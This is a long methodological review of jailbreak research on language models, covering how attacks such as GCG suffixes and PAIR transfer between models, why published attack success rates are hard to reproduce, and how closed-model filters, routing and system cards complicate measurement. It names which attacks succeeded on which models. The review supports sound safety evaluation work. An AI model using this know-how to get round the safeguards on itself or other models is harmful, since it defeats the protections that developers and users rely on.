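The attacks differ in how much they depend on the source model. A role-play or persuasive framing exploits something most chat models learn, such as following instructions or continuing a story. A search that uses a model's internals can find a string that works only because of that model's parameters. Images may be an extreme case, because a search can fit one model very closely by making tiny changes to every pixel. Angell and colleagues tested only text models, so their finding about similarity may not extend to images. The GCG results from Cai and colleagues seem to contradict the explanation that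 attacks differ in their dependence on the source model, but they are weak evidence because they lack a no-attack control.

Transfer also depends on the target model. Llama 3.2 was the hardest of the four models to jailbreak with suffixes, even when they came from Llama 3.2 itself, so the failure of suffixes from another model is not surprising. The type of safety training doesn't fully explain such differences. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 both had preference training, yet suffixes carried over between requests most often on Qwen2.5 and least often on Llama 3.2. Vicuna, which had no preference training, fell in between after Ball and colleagues excluded the requests it answered without a suffix.

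The same data can look like a success or a failure depending on which suffixes a paper reports. Suppose a researcher develops 100 suffixes, of which five work on half of the requests on a target model and 95 never work. A paper about typical suffixes would report a failure to transfer, because the average rate is 2.5%, while a paper about the best suffix would report 50%. Both figures are correct, but the second describes transfer only if the researcher identified the best suffix without using the target. If the researcher tried all 100 on the target first, they used its responses as part of the search.

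The rule for success also differs. Angell and colleagues use ten responses per prompt, so they count as successful many weak prompts that a study with one response would usually record as failures. Their prompts also came from a fixed public collection, and most had not been adapted to any of the 20 models, so the experiment measures whether models are vulnerable to the same known jailbreaks. Meade and colleagues asked whether a string fitted to one model also works on others. Such a string can fail to transfer even if the 20 models share many other weaknesses.

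### What open weights control

With open-weight models, a researcher can store the exact parameters and repeat a test years later under the same settings, with no hidden instructions or filters. Any drop in success between the source and target models must then come from the models themselves, the judge or chance. The researcher can estimate how much of the drop is regression to the mean by sampling fresh responses from the source. Researchers can also test transfer in both directions, even for attacks that need a model's internals, and can compute measures that require access to activations, such as neighbour similarity and suffix push.

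For the same reason, nobody outside the developer can calculate these measures for a closed model. Even if similarity predicts transfer perfectly among open-weight models, an outside researcher can't use it to find the best stand-in for a closed one.

The open-weight targets in these experiments are also much smaller than frontier models, with at most 70 billion parameters, and all are at least a year old. Some attacks that worked on open-weight models failed on closed ones of the same period. In direct tests by Xu and colleagues, LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 99% of requests with DeepSeek-V3 and on 5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This shows that the same attack can have very different success rates on two capable models, although the tests didn't measure transfer.

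Researchers can roughly estimate how well the findings would extend to an unfamiliar model by fitting the relationship between similarity and transfer on all but one model family, then predicting the results for the remaining family. If those predictions are poor, there is little reason to trust similar predictions about a frontier model.

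## Attempts to reproduce published attack success rates

If a second team gets a lower attack success rate than a paper reported, the attack may be weaker than reported, or the second team may have used a different judge, a changed target or a faulty copy of the attack. Three tests can separate these causes if the original team kept its attack prompts and responses.

| Test | What the second team reuses | What it does again | What a different rate points to |
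|---|---|---|---|
| Re-judging stored responses | Requests, attack prompts, responses | Judging and calculation | The judge, the rule for success, or an arithmetic mistake |
| Re-running stored attack prompts | Requests, attack prompts | Responses and judging | Chance in the responses, different settings, or a changed target |
| Regenerating the attack from the paper | Requests, if the paper names them | Everything else | Any of the above, luck in the search, coding differences, or missing details |

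Re-judging and re-running are reproductions because they reuse the study's own material. Regenerating the attack is a replication. Most papers claim that a method works beyond one batch of prompts, and only regenerating the attack tests that claim.

Suppose a paper reports an ASR of 80%. A second team gets 78% when it re-judges the original responses, 65% when it re-runs the original prompts and 50% when it regenerates the attack prompts. Judging then accounts for about 2 points of the shortfall, new responses for 13 and new attack prompts for 15. A team that only regenerated the attack prompts would see a 30-point shortfall and couldn't tell where it came from.

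When the same responses are re-judged and the attack success rate (ASR) changes, the difference comes from the judge, not the model or the attack, and it can be large. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attack methods on 25 models and scored the same 5.27 million responses with both the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's trained judge. StrongREJECT gave lower ASRs, as expected from its stricter definition of success. But the gap between the judges varied, with reported discrepancies of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. A team that switched judges therefore couldn't correct for the change by adding a fixed number of points.

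Re-running an attack often gives a lower success rate than the published one, even when nobody has made a mistake. If the original team kept prompts after a single success, some of them succeeded partly by chance, so their success rate regresses to the mean when they are run again. The fair comparison for a re-run is the original team's rate on fresh responses to those prompts, if the team measured one.

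A failed attempt to regenerate an attack is the hardest to interpret, because any step could have caused the failure. A successful attempt is more informative, because it shows that other people could get a similar rate from the description.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to reimplement 30 attacks from 26 papers. A planner model lists each attack's steps, prompts and default settings. A coder model writes the attack from this plan, and an auditor model compares the code with the plan line by line, without running it. The coder then corrects any deviations, for up to a fixed number of rounds. The models could also read the original authors' code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the text of the paper for the other 8.

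Fang and colleagues first tested each attack under its own paper's settings, with the same dataset, target and attack parameters, and the same judge where feasible. If a paper had several targets, they used the most recent GPT model in its main results. Three of the papers had used human judges, which they replaced with GPT-4o. They left out attacks that need access to a model's internals, so they didn't test GCG, which transfer studies often use.

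On average, the replicated ASR was 0.26 percentage points higher than the published one. This average is close to zero partly because large errors in opposite directions cancel. Ignoring the sign, the average difference was 5.9 points, and the standard deviation of the differences was 8.2 points. Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, six missed by 5 to 10 points, and six missed by more than 10:

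| Attack | Published ASR | Replicated ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

The paper reports a mean absolute difference of 5.7 points, calculated from the printed difference for each attack, but three of these don't match the rates beside them. TrojFill's success rate, for example, fell from 97.0% to 87.5%, a difference of −9.5 points, but the paper prints −6.3. The error is small, and readers can find it only because the paper lists both rates for every attack.

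A plain-language summary of *Jailbreak Foundry* describes the replicated rates as "usually matching" the published ones. This is fair for the 18 attacks within 5 points, but the four large overshoots are not successful replications. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point gain for SATA-MLM to more persistent retries and fewer invalid prompts, so they built a stronger attack than the published one. For ReNeLLM, a manual check found that the new code used a fixed temperature of 0.5, whereas the original drew a new value for each call. It is unclear whether this explains the 13.5-point difference.

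ISA had the largest shortfall, although the main logic of its reproduction already matched the official code. Fang and colleagues suspect the gap comes from details such as message formatting and the default limit on response length. SCP had no official code.

The direction of the misses also varied with the published ASR, which the overall average does not show. The 15 attacks with a published ASR of at least 90% fell by 3.2 points on average, while the other 15 rose by 3.7. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since an attack published at 98% can gain only 2 points. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because some of the highest published rates were probably high by luck.

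Chance could explain much of the spread. Many of the AdvBench rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests they were measured on 50 requests. JailbreakBench rates such as 78.1% and 90.6% correspond to 25 and 29 successes out of 32. At the average ASR of 84%, two independent runs on 50 requests each would typically differ by about 7 points. Most of the 30 results are therefore compatible with a correct replication, but many are also compatible with a real loss of 10 points.

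Rerunning the original code on the same targets would have been a useful control. Without it, a shortfall could come from the new implementation or from a change in a hosted model since the paper appeared. Fang and colleagues made this comparison for an attack called Past-Tense, but with only three requests. The original and new implementations both succeeded on the same two requests and failed on the third.

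### Tuning towards the published rate

Six attacks initially fell more than 10 points short. For each, Fang and colleagues had another coding model look for differences that might explain the gap and correct the code. They kept the new version unless its ASR was lower. The average shortfall for these six dropped from 16.2 points to 7.6.

No attack got a second round for scoring too high, although four exceeded the published rate by more than 10 points. This one-sided rule raises the overall average by about 1.7 points, because six of the 30 attacks improved by 8.6 points. Without that improvement, the average difference would have been about −1.5 points, not +0.26. Regression to the mean also raises second-round results, since low first results would tend to rise on a second run even with unchanged code.

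Tuning weakens the test for those six attacks. If a team uses the published rate to decide when to keep working, a match is no longer independent evidence that the rate was right. The damage is limited because each attack got only one extra round and the corrected code still had to follow the plan. Correcting a real mistake also makes the replication better. But looking only at the other 24 attacks doesn't avoid the problem, because they were left out of the second round on the grounds that their results didn't fall far short of the published rates.

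In a stricter design, researchers would finalize the code before anyone saw an ASR, report the first result for every attack, and review results above the published rate as carefully as those below it. They could then report corrected versions separately, testing them on requests they had not used to make the corrections.

A replicated rate also depends on who reimplements the attack. Fang and colleagues rebuilt three of the attacks with a team of three models, changing or removing one model at a time. Across six versions of the team, the ASR for ReNeLLM ranged from 54% to 72.4%, which includes the published 58.9%. The ASR for GTA fell from 100% to 46% with a different planner. Independent researchers who got 46% might easily have concluded that the GTA paper was wrong.

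Official code fills in missing details, but it doesn't always bring the result closer to the published one. In a test on five attacks, the average ASR was 66.5% when the models had only the paper and 86.3% when they could also read the official code. The published average was 77.0%, about 10 points above the versions without code and 9 points below those with it. GTA's ASR rose 48.6 points with the code and matched the published rate. For ABJ, EquaCode and SATA-ELP, the version without code was closer to the published rate.

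These five attacks probably exaggerate the benefit of code, because Fang and colleagues chose some of them for their large gains over the published rates. In the main results, the 8 attacks without official code averaged 4.5 points below their published rates, and the 22 with code averaged 2.0 points above. Even this difference is uncertain, because the attacks without code had higher published rates and so could fall further.

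### The same attacks under one protocol

Matching each paper's settings tests whether its result can be repeated, but it doesn't make results comparable across papers. Fang and colleagues therefore reran all 30 attacks on AdvBench requests with GPT-4o as the only judge. The ten targets were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B.

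The published rates are a poor guide to the results on GPT-5.1:

| Attack | Published ASR | Original target | ASR on GPT-5.1, shared protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 95.0% | GPT-4o | 78% |
| TAP | 94.0% | GPT-4o | 0% |
| AIM | 94.0% | GPT-4 | 0% |
| JAIL-CON-CIT | 92.0% | GPT-4o | 94% |
| JAIL-CON-CVT | 79.0% | GPT-4o | 90% |
| DeepInception | 41.6% | GPT-4 | 0% |

TAP's success rate was 15 percentage points higher than JAIL-CON-CVT's in their own papers but 90 points lower on GPT-5.1. Most of that reversal probably comes from the newer target rather than the change of protocol. A comparison on GPT-4o is rougher but involves less change of target. The 19 attacks whose papers used GPT-4o averaged 88% when replicated under their own settings, while all 30 attacks averaged 74.5% on GPT-4o under the shared protocol. However, the drop may have little to do with the protocol, because the 30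 include 11 attacks published with other targets.

An average over attacks can also hide a serious weakness. GPT-OSS-120B had a mean ASR of 9.1%, and half of the attacks never succeeded on it, but Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests and RTS-Attack on 51%. A study that tested only a few of the other attacks could have reported that the model was almost immune.

Fang and colleagues also compare families of attacks, and in their ICML 2026 slides they emphasise that the better family depends on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts after seeing the target's responses had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try independent random variants. On GPT-5.1, the random variants averaged 50.9% and the attacks that revise their prompts averaged 26.8%.

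The reversal on GPT-5.1 depends on a single paper. The random-variant family has five members, and two are the JAIL-CON attacks, with ASRs of 94% and 90%. To give the published mean, the other three must average about 23.5%, slightly below the 26.8% for the attacks that use feedback. The result therefore shows that JAIL-CON works well on GPT-5.1, but is weak evidence about random variants in general.

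Each attack kept its own budget under the shared protocol, and PAIR and GTA used far more tokens per request than ReNeLLM, EquaCode or AIR. Fang and colleagues chose this to stay faithful to the original papers, but it means the rankings still reflect both the strength of an attack and the size of its budget.

They describe the uneven results across models as limited transferability, but many of those results come from direct attacks. PAIR, for example, searches for new prompts against each target model, so its results show how widely the method works, not how well its prompts transfer.

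### One attack, six implementations

Fang and colleagues could only guess that formatting and default settings explained the result for ISA. Beyer and colleagues changed such details one or two at a time, using GCG on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 250 search steps on each of the first 100 HarmBench requests and counted a request as a success if the string from any step worked.

| Chat template | Token filter | Numerical precision | ASR |
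|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Default in the Hugging Face library | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's recommended template | Standard GCG code | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's recommended template | Strict, but allows non-ASCII characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's recommended template | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

A careful researcher might use any of the six versions. Beyer and colleagues say that 8-bit precision lowers the ASR by 14%, but this compares 71% with the 85% for a different chat template. With the same template, the ASR drops from 77% to 71%.

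Chance may account for part of the range from 71% to 85%. If the five versions with a system message had the same true ASR and independent results, the highest and lowest would still differ by about 10 percentage points on average with 100 requests each. Using the same requests for each version should reduce this difference, but each version also ran a new random search. The fall to 47% without a system message is too large to attribute plausibly to chance. Removing the message made the attack weaker, although one might expect developer instructions to make a model safer.

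GCG works with tokens, but an attacker has to send text. Some token sequences change when converted to text and back, so nobody could produce them by typing. GCG's token filter should discard these sequences, along with the chat template's special markers, but Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used implementations often fail to do so. An attack prompt that depends on such a sequence can count as a success on the source model and then fail when the researcher sends its text to a closed model, or even back to the source.

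Whitespace had an even larger effect in a separate experiment on Llama 2 7B. The model begins every response with a space token, which is invisible in the finished text. GCG searches for a string that makes the model likely to open its response with a particular phrase. If the researcher leaves the space out of that phrase, the search has to work against the model's strong tendency to produce a space first. After 250 steps, the ASR was 91% with the space and 63% without it. The faulty version runs normally and finds many working strings, so a researcher would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

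In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues reported an ASR of 3% for GCG on Llama 2 7B, whereas Beyer and colleagues reported 91%. Chao and colleagues tested one finished string per request and used Llama 2's safety-focused system prompt. Beyer and colleagues counted a success at any step and used no system prompt. The requests and judges also differed. Both figures could therefore be correct, and neither is a failed replication of the other, but a reader who saw only the attack and model names would reasonably think that one was wrong.

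An implementation error in the source model may make the target model in a transfer study look more resistant than it is. If a whitespace mistake weakens the attack prompts found on the source, and few of them work on the target, the researcher might conclude that the target resists transferred attacks, when a correct search would have produced stronger prompts.

### What papers leave out

A second team can match these settings only if it knows them. Fang and colleagues found papers that omit the decoding settings, the rules for retrying, or the way the code formats messages. Beyer and colleagues add that some papers entirely omit the method for judging success. Without it, even a team with the original responses can't confidently recalculate the ASR. The same problem arises if the released code generates attack prompts but doesn't calculate the ASR, because the team must guess how to treat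 errors, empty responses and multiple attempts at one request.

Attack success rates are also hard to reproduce when a paper tests a subset of requests without saying which ones, because the selection can matter a lot. In JailbreakBench's results, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 58% of the 55 requests written for JailbreakBench and 83% of the 18 taken from AdvBench. Against GPT-3.5, the rates were 65% and 89%. The AdvBench part is small and the pattern didn't hold on GPT-4, but a team that happened to test an easier part of a dataset could report a much higher ASR with the same attack.

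Researchers who don't identify the subset of requests they tested also create more work for later teams. Beyer and colleagues point out that other teams can't reuse the published rate as a baseline, so they have to run the old attack again on their own requests. These repeated runs may use more computation in total than the first team saved by running a small test.

Response length is a less obvious omission. JailbreakBench stops each response after 150 tokens by default, while Beyer and colleagues let the model finish. Under the 150-token limit, a model that starts to comply and then refuses could count as jailbroken, and one that opens with a long disclaimer might be cut off before the harmful part. Beyer and colleagues prefer complete responses because these are what users receive.

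Many authors have also withheld their attack prompts, usually for fear of misuse, so others cannot re-run the attacks. Chao and colleagues list withheld prompts among the main obstacles to reproducing jailbreak research, together with closed code and changing commercial models. Even public prompts can disappear. Researchers often used Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared handwritten jailbreaks, but it has gone offline.

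### What JailbreakBench stores

JailbreakBench publishes a record, called an artifact, for each attack and target. The record contains the attack's settings and, for every request, the attack prompt, the response, the judge's verdict, and the number of queries and tokens used. The accompanying software fixes the system prompts, chat templates, response length and temperature, and includes the judge's full instructions. For results submitted to the public leaderboard, the record also contains the date and whether the model ran locally or through a hosting service.

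These records are enough to re-judge and re-run the attacks. If the source and target models received the same attack prompts, researchers can also match the two models' records by request and calculate the conditional transfer rate and the lift.

The records are less useful for regenerating an attack, because JailbreakBench deliberately doesn't standardise how people write their attacks. They also contain only one response to each finished prompt, generated at temperature 0, so they don't show how reliably the prompt works under normal sampling. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording every attempt and reporting how the failure rate changes with the number of attempts, which would provide this information.

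Chao and colleagues used their system to check whether an open-weight model's ASR depends on where the model runs. For some models, particularly Vicuna, the ASR through the hosting service Together AI differed from the local ASR by at most 1 to 3 points. They accept results from either setup but prefer local runs, where the only remaining randomness comes from the GPUs and is usually negligible.

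A gap of 1 to 3 points is small compared with the effects of a missing system message or a mishandled space, but it is a net figure. If eight of 100 requests changed from success to failure and six changed the other way, the ASR would fall by only 2 points, even though 14 results had changed. These changes could affect a conditional transfer rate more, because it depends on which prompts succeeded as well as how many. Comparing the stored responses one by one would show how often such offsetting changes occur.

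Stored prompts can also reveal that a closed model has changed. In the published results, GCG strings found on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5. After releasing the strings, Chao and colleagues sent them to OpenAI's models again in June 2024, and the ASR was only about 5%. They suspect OpenAI had updated its safeguards. Anyone can still re-judge the original responses from the records, but can no longer check whether the 47% was correct by rerunning the prompts.

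## Tests of deployed closed models

A closed model is one part of a company's service, and the company can change any part without telling anyone. When the GCG strings in JailbreakBench stopped working on GPT-3.5, outsiders could measure the drop but couldn't inspect the service to find the cause.

### What can change between two tests

A provider may update a model without changing its name. If a second team then measures a lower attack success rate (ASR), both teams' measurements may be correct. Providers also sell dated versions, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which should stay the same, but outsiders can't inspect the parameters to check.

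A model's chat website and API can filter prompts differently. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, noticed that Claude's chat website often returned no text, apparently because a filter had rejected the prompt. The API had no such filter, so the same attack prompt could fail on the website and work through the API.

A provider can also adjust a filter after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, explains that the company has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. An attack prompt that the filter blocked in September might get through a few months later, even if the model is unchanged. A blocked prompt counts as a failed attack if the estimand concerns the service, but as missing data if it concerns the model, because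 the model never received the prompt.

Hidden system prompts can matter just as much. Park and colleagues found that adding a personality description sharply raised one attack's success rate. A provider that rewrites its chat app's hidden prompt could unintentionally cause a similar shift, and a tester could not reproduce the old wording.

The outputs of hosted models also vary at random, as Monteuuis and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. Chao and colleagues note that GPT-4's outputs vary even with a fixed seed. Testers can't set the temperature to 0 on some newer models. According to TecAdmin's roundup *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and users can't turn off the model's reasoning. A team that tested older models with greedy decoding therefore can't use the same protocol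 on this one, but it can still send each attack prompt several times and estimate the chance of success.

A provider may also suspend an account that sends many harmful requests. Suppose an attack would succeed on 30 of 100 requests, and the provider suspends the account after the 60th. If the tester's software records the error messages for the remaining 40 as refusals, the measured ASR will be about 18%. Leaving those 40 out gives about 30%, but only if the first 60 requests were representative of the full set. If the test set is ordered by category, the missing requests may all come from the last few categories.

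Providers eventually retire closed models. TecAdmin gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2, one year after its release. Once a model is retired, other teams can check the results only by re-judging stored responses.

### When a different model answers

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced Fable 5, a model whose safeguards pass queries on certain topics to Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. The share could be far higher in a jailbreak test, because the safeguards target the kinds of requests that make up a harmful test set.

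Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Responses recorded under the name Fable 5.2 can therefore come from three models. The safeguards a tester faces also depend on their account. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only organisations that pass the company's checks can apply to use it.

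Let r be the share of attack prompts that the safeguards divert, a the success rate on prompts that Fable answers itself, and b the success rate on the diverted ones. The ASR for the whole service is

(1 − r) × a + r × b.

Suppose the safeguards divert 40% of the attack prompts, Fable gives a harmful answer to 5% of the rest, and the substitute gives one to 20% of those it receives. The ASR is then 11%. If the company narrows the safeguards so that they divert only 20%, and both models' rates of harmful answers stay the same, the ASR falls to 8%. The service looks safer, although neither model has changed and the safeguards divert fewer attack prompts.

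The rate at which safeguards block requests can change between versions. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on its own products. That figure comes mostly from ordinary use, so the change for attack prompts may be smaller. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

Routing does more damage to a transfer study. Suppose a researcher develops 100 attack prompts on Opus 4.8 that succeed there 80% of the time on fresh responses, then sends them to Fable 5. If the safeguards divert 40 of them back to Opus 4.8, about 32 will succeed. If Fable 5 answers the other 60 and gives a harmful answer to 5%, there will be 3 more successes. The researcher would report that 35% of the prompts transferred from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, even though Opus 4.8 itself produced nearly all the successes.

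*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an external study, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, enough to make sampling error small. But if Opus 4.8 wrote some of the responses credited to Fable 5, any measured difference between the models understates the actual difference in their behaviour. The testers also re-judged every apparent success by a majority vote of three models but did not re-judge apparent failures, so this step could only lower the measured attack success rate.

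### The 2023 transfer results

Zou and colleagues provided the first widely known evidence that attack prompts found on open-weight models could work on commercial ones. They ran GCG on two sizes of Vicuna at once, looking for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests. They did this twice with different random seeds, and a third time with two versions of Guanaco, another open-weight model, added as sources. They then attached the suffixes to 388 test requests and sent the combined prompts to five closed models.

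| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| The three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes succeeds | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

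The no-attack control strongly supports the main finding. On GPT-3.5, a suffix fitted only to other models raised the ASR from 1.8% to 47.4%. The size of the effect varies between rows of the results table, and the often-quoted rates of 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4 allow the attacker up to four attempts per request. The paper's summary gives a rate of over 50% for black-box models "such as GPT-4", although the table shows 46.9% for GPT-4.

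The suffixes also tended to work on the same requests. If their successes on GPT-4 had been independent, the three suffixes with known rates would together have succeeded on about 65% of the requests (1 − 0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758), and the fourth would have added more. All four together succeeded on only 46.9%.

Zou and colleagues took one response to each prompt from the GPT and Claude models, at temperature 0. For PaLM 2 they used the default temperature of 0.9, because it produced more harmful responses, and counted a success if any of eight responses was harmful. The table's last row therefore allows up to 32 responses per request on PaLM 2 but at most 4 on GPT-4, so we can't tell from the table which of the two was easier to break.

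Claude 2's low rates could reflect better safety training or, as Zou and colleagues suggest, a more distant relation to Vicuna. Vicuna's developers trained it on responses from ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers are known to transfer better between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this explanation by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. Until such tests are done, it remains possible that the ranking of the five targets partly reflects how closely each is related to Vicuna.

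The length of the search affected transfer. In the search with four source models, the average success rate on closed models rose during the first half and then declined, even though the suffix kept improving by GCG's measure. A long search apparently fits the suffix too closely to its source models. Two teams using the same code, sources and targets could therefore report different transfer rates because one stopped after fewer steps.

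Zou and colleagues also had one author reword the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, with 30 seconds for each, and nearly all then succeeded. This was a direct attack by a person who could see the target's responses, so the resulting rate of almost 100% isn't a transfer rate.

### The decline by June 2024

Chao and colleagues published much lower rates for GPT-4 in 2024. They also used GCG suffixes from Vicuna, but almost everything else in the experiment was different.

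| | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Chao and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 version | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 |
| GPT-4 version | gpt-4-0314 | gpt-4-0125-preview |
| Suffixes | Shared by all requests | A separate one for each request |
| Requests | 388 | 100 |
| Judge | List of refusal phrases | Llama-3-70B |
| ASR on GPT-3.5 | 47.4% with one suffix | 47% |
| ASR on GPT-4 | 29.1% with one suffix | 4% |

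The last two rows don't show that OpenAI fixed GPT-4 and left GPT-3.5 alone. The GPT-3.5 rates match, but the model could have become more resistant while separate suffixes for each request made the attack stronger. Chao and colleagues think that GCG scored lower in their tests than in earlier ones mainly because they chose harder requests and a stricter judge. On a set of 300 labelled responses, Zou and colleagues' word list agreed with people 56.0% of the time and wrongly counted 64.2% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the figures were 90.7% and 11.6%. These error rates can't be used to correct the 2023 results, because a third of the responses were to harmless questions, whose ordinary answers contain no refusal. They do show that the change of judge alone could have lowered the ASR considerably.

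The drop to about 5% on 5 June 2024 is much better evidence of a change at OpenAI, because Chao and colleagues sent the same stored suffixes again. GPT-4 was already at 4%, so the decline must be on GPT-3.5. A fall from 47 successes in 100 to about 5 is far too large to be sampling error. Regression to the mean doesn't explain it either, because the search selected the suffixes for success on Vicuna, so the original 47% was already a fresh measurement on GPT-3.5.

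Chao and colleagues call safety patches the likely cause of the decline on GPT-3.5. They report the new rate in one sentence of an appendix, without naming the model versions or the judge, so a change in either could also explain it. "Patch" could mean retraining the model or putting a filter in front of it. In the same paper, they tested a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, as it usually does to GCG's strings of odd characters. On Vicuna, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3%. PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences, stayed at 69%, and a popular role-play template stayed at 90%. OpenAI could have caused the whole decline on GPT-3.5 by adding a similar filter, without changing the model.

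Another result in the paper suggests a broader change. The filter barely affected PAIR's prompts on Vicuna and lowered their success rate on GPT-4 only from 34% to 30%, but on GPT-3.5 the rate fell from 71% to 17%. A second mild defence, deleting words that aren't in an English dictionary, left PAIR at 61% on Vicuna and 25% on GPT-4, but at 18% on GPT-3.5. It is odd that two unrelated defences would both have little effect on two models but remove three-quarters of the successes on GPT-3.5. One explanation is that GPT-3.5 had changed by the time Chao and colleagues tested the defences, and refused readable jailbreaks as well. Another is regression to the mean, since PAIR selects its prompts by their success on the target. Sending the PAIR prompts to GPT-3.5 again without a defence would have shown whether the defences were responsible.

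Chao and colleagues also suspect that the GPT models were patched against the role-play template, which failed on every request with both of them. This is plausible because the template was well known, but it also failed on every request with Llama 2. A success rate of zero alone therefore doesn't show that a provider reacted to a particular jailbreak after release.

### What developers publish

Developers have much better access to their own models than outsiders do. They know which version they are testing, can switch filters on and off, and don't risk account suspension. But the figures in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release, are hard to compare between companies.

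The number of attempts is one reason. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives the following ASRs for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, drawing on Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model:

| Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.0% |

The highest attack success rate for Opus 4.5, 63.0%, is about 13 times the lowest, 4.7%. Suppose another developer published only a 45% rate for its own model, measured with ten attempts. That model would seem safer than Opus 4.5 if a reader compared it with the 63.0% figure, but almost ten times as vulnerable if they used the 4.7% figure. When both models face ten attempts, Opus 4.5 is somewhat more resistant.

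The best-of-K formula can't convert one of these rates into another. Starting from the 4.7%, it gives 38% after ten attempts, which is close to the published figure, but 99% after a hundred, which is well above it. The published rates fit quite well with a different pattern, in which about 63% of the cases have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the rest never succeed. If that were right, attempts beyond the hundredth would add almost nothing. Other patterns could fit the three published rates equally well and imply that the rate keeps rising.

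These figures are also not transfer rates, because the security company Gray Swan ran campaigns that adapted to Opus 4.5's responses. Prompts developed on another model may have a much lower success rate. ASR also varied with the setting, and VentureBeat reports 0% for Opus 4.5 in the tests where it operated a computer with extended reasoning.

A second difficulty is that a company may test one configuration and sell another. For the agentic tests of Opus 5.5, in which the model carries out tasks with software tools, Anthropic turned off the additional safeguards it uses in production. Opus 5.5 then refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result describes the model's own tendency to refuse, so customers should see fewer harmful responses than the tests suggest. For the card covering Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran the standard safety tests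 on Mythos, although the more widely available Fable has stricter safeguards. Both choices are sensible for studying a model, but they make Anthropic's rates hard to compare with those of a company that tests its complete service.

Some statements in the Opus 5.5 card aren't rates. Anthropic describes the model's cyber safeguards as "comparably robust" to those of Fable 5.1 and says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How much that lack of evidence means depends on how long and how hard people searched. On election integrity, Anthropic notes that Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Opus 5 but within the margin of error. Mentioning the margin is useful because a reader who saw only the two scores might take the difference for a real decline.

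Companies also differ in what they disclose. When Claude Opus 4.6 was new, VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures and found that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent to Anthropic's figures on how attack success rises with repeated attempts. That comparison predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so it is no guide to current system cards. Such gaps can make a table of system-card results misleading, because a company that publishes a high success rate for 100 attempts may look worse than one that never ran the test or never released the results.

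### Comparisons by outside testers

An outside tester can at least send the same prompts to every company's model. The largest such comparison here comes from a vendor. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report tests by Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in finding that standard tests miss risks. They cover 15 closed models, with 2,006 single prompts sent to each. They also cover 6,986 attacks spread over several turns, in which the attacker could react to the model's replies. These are some of the ASRs:

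| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

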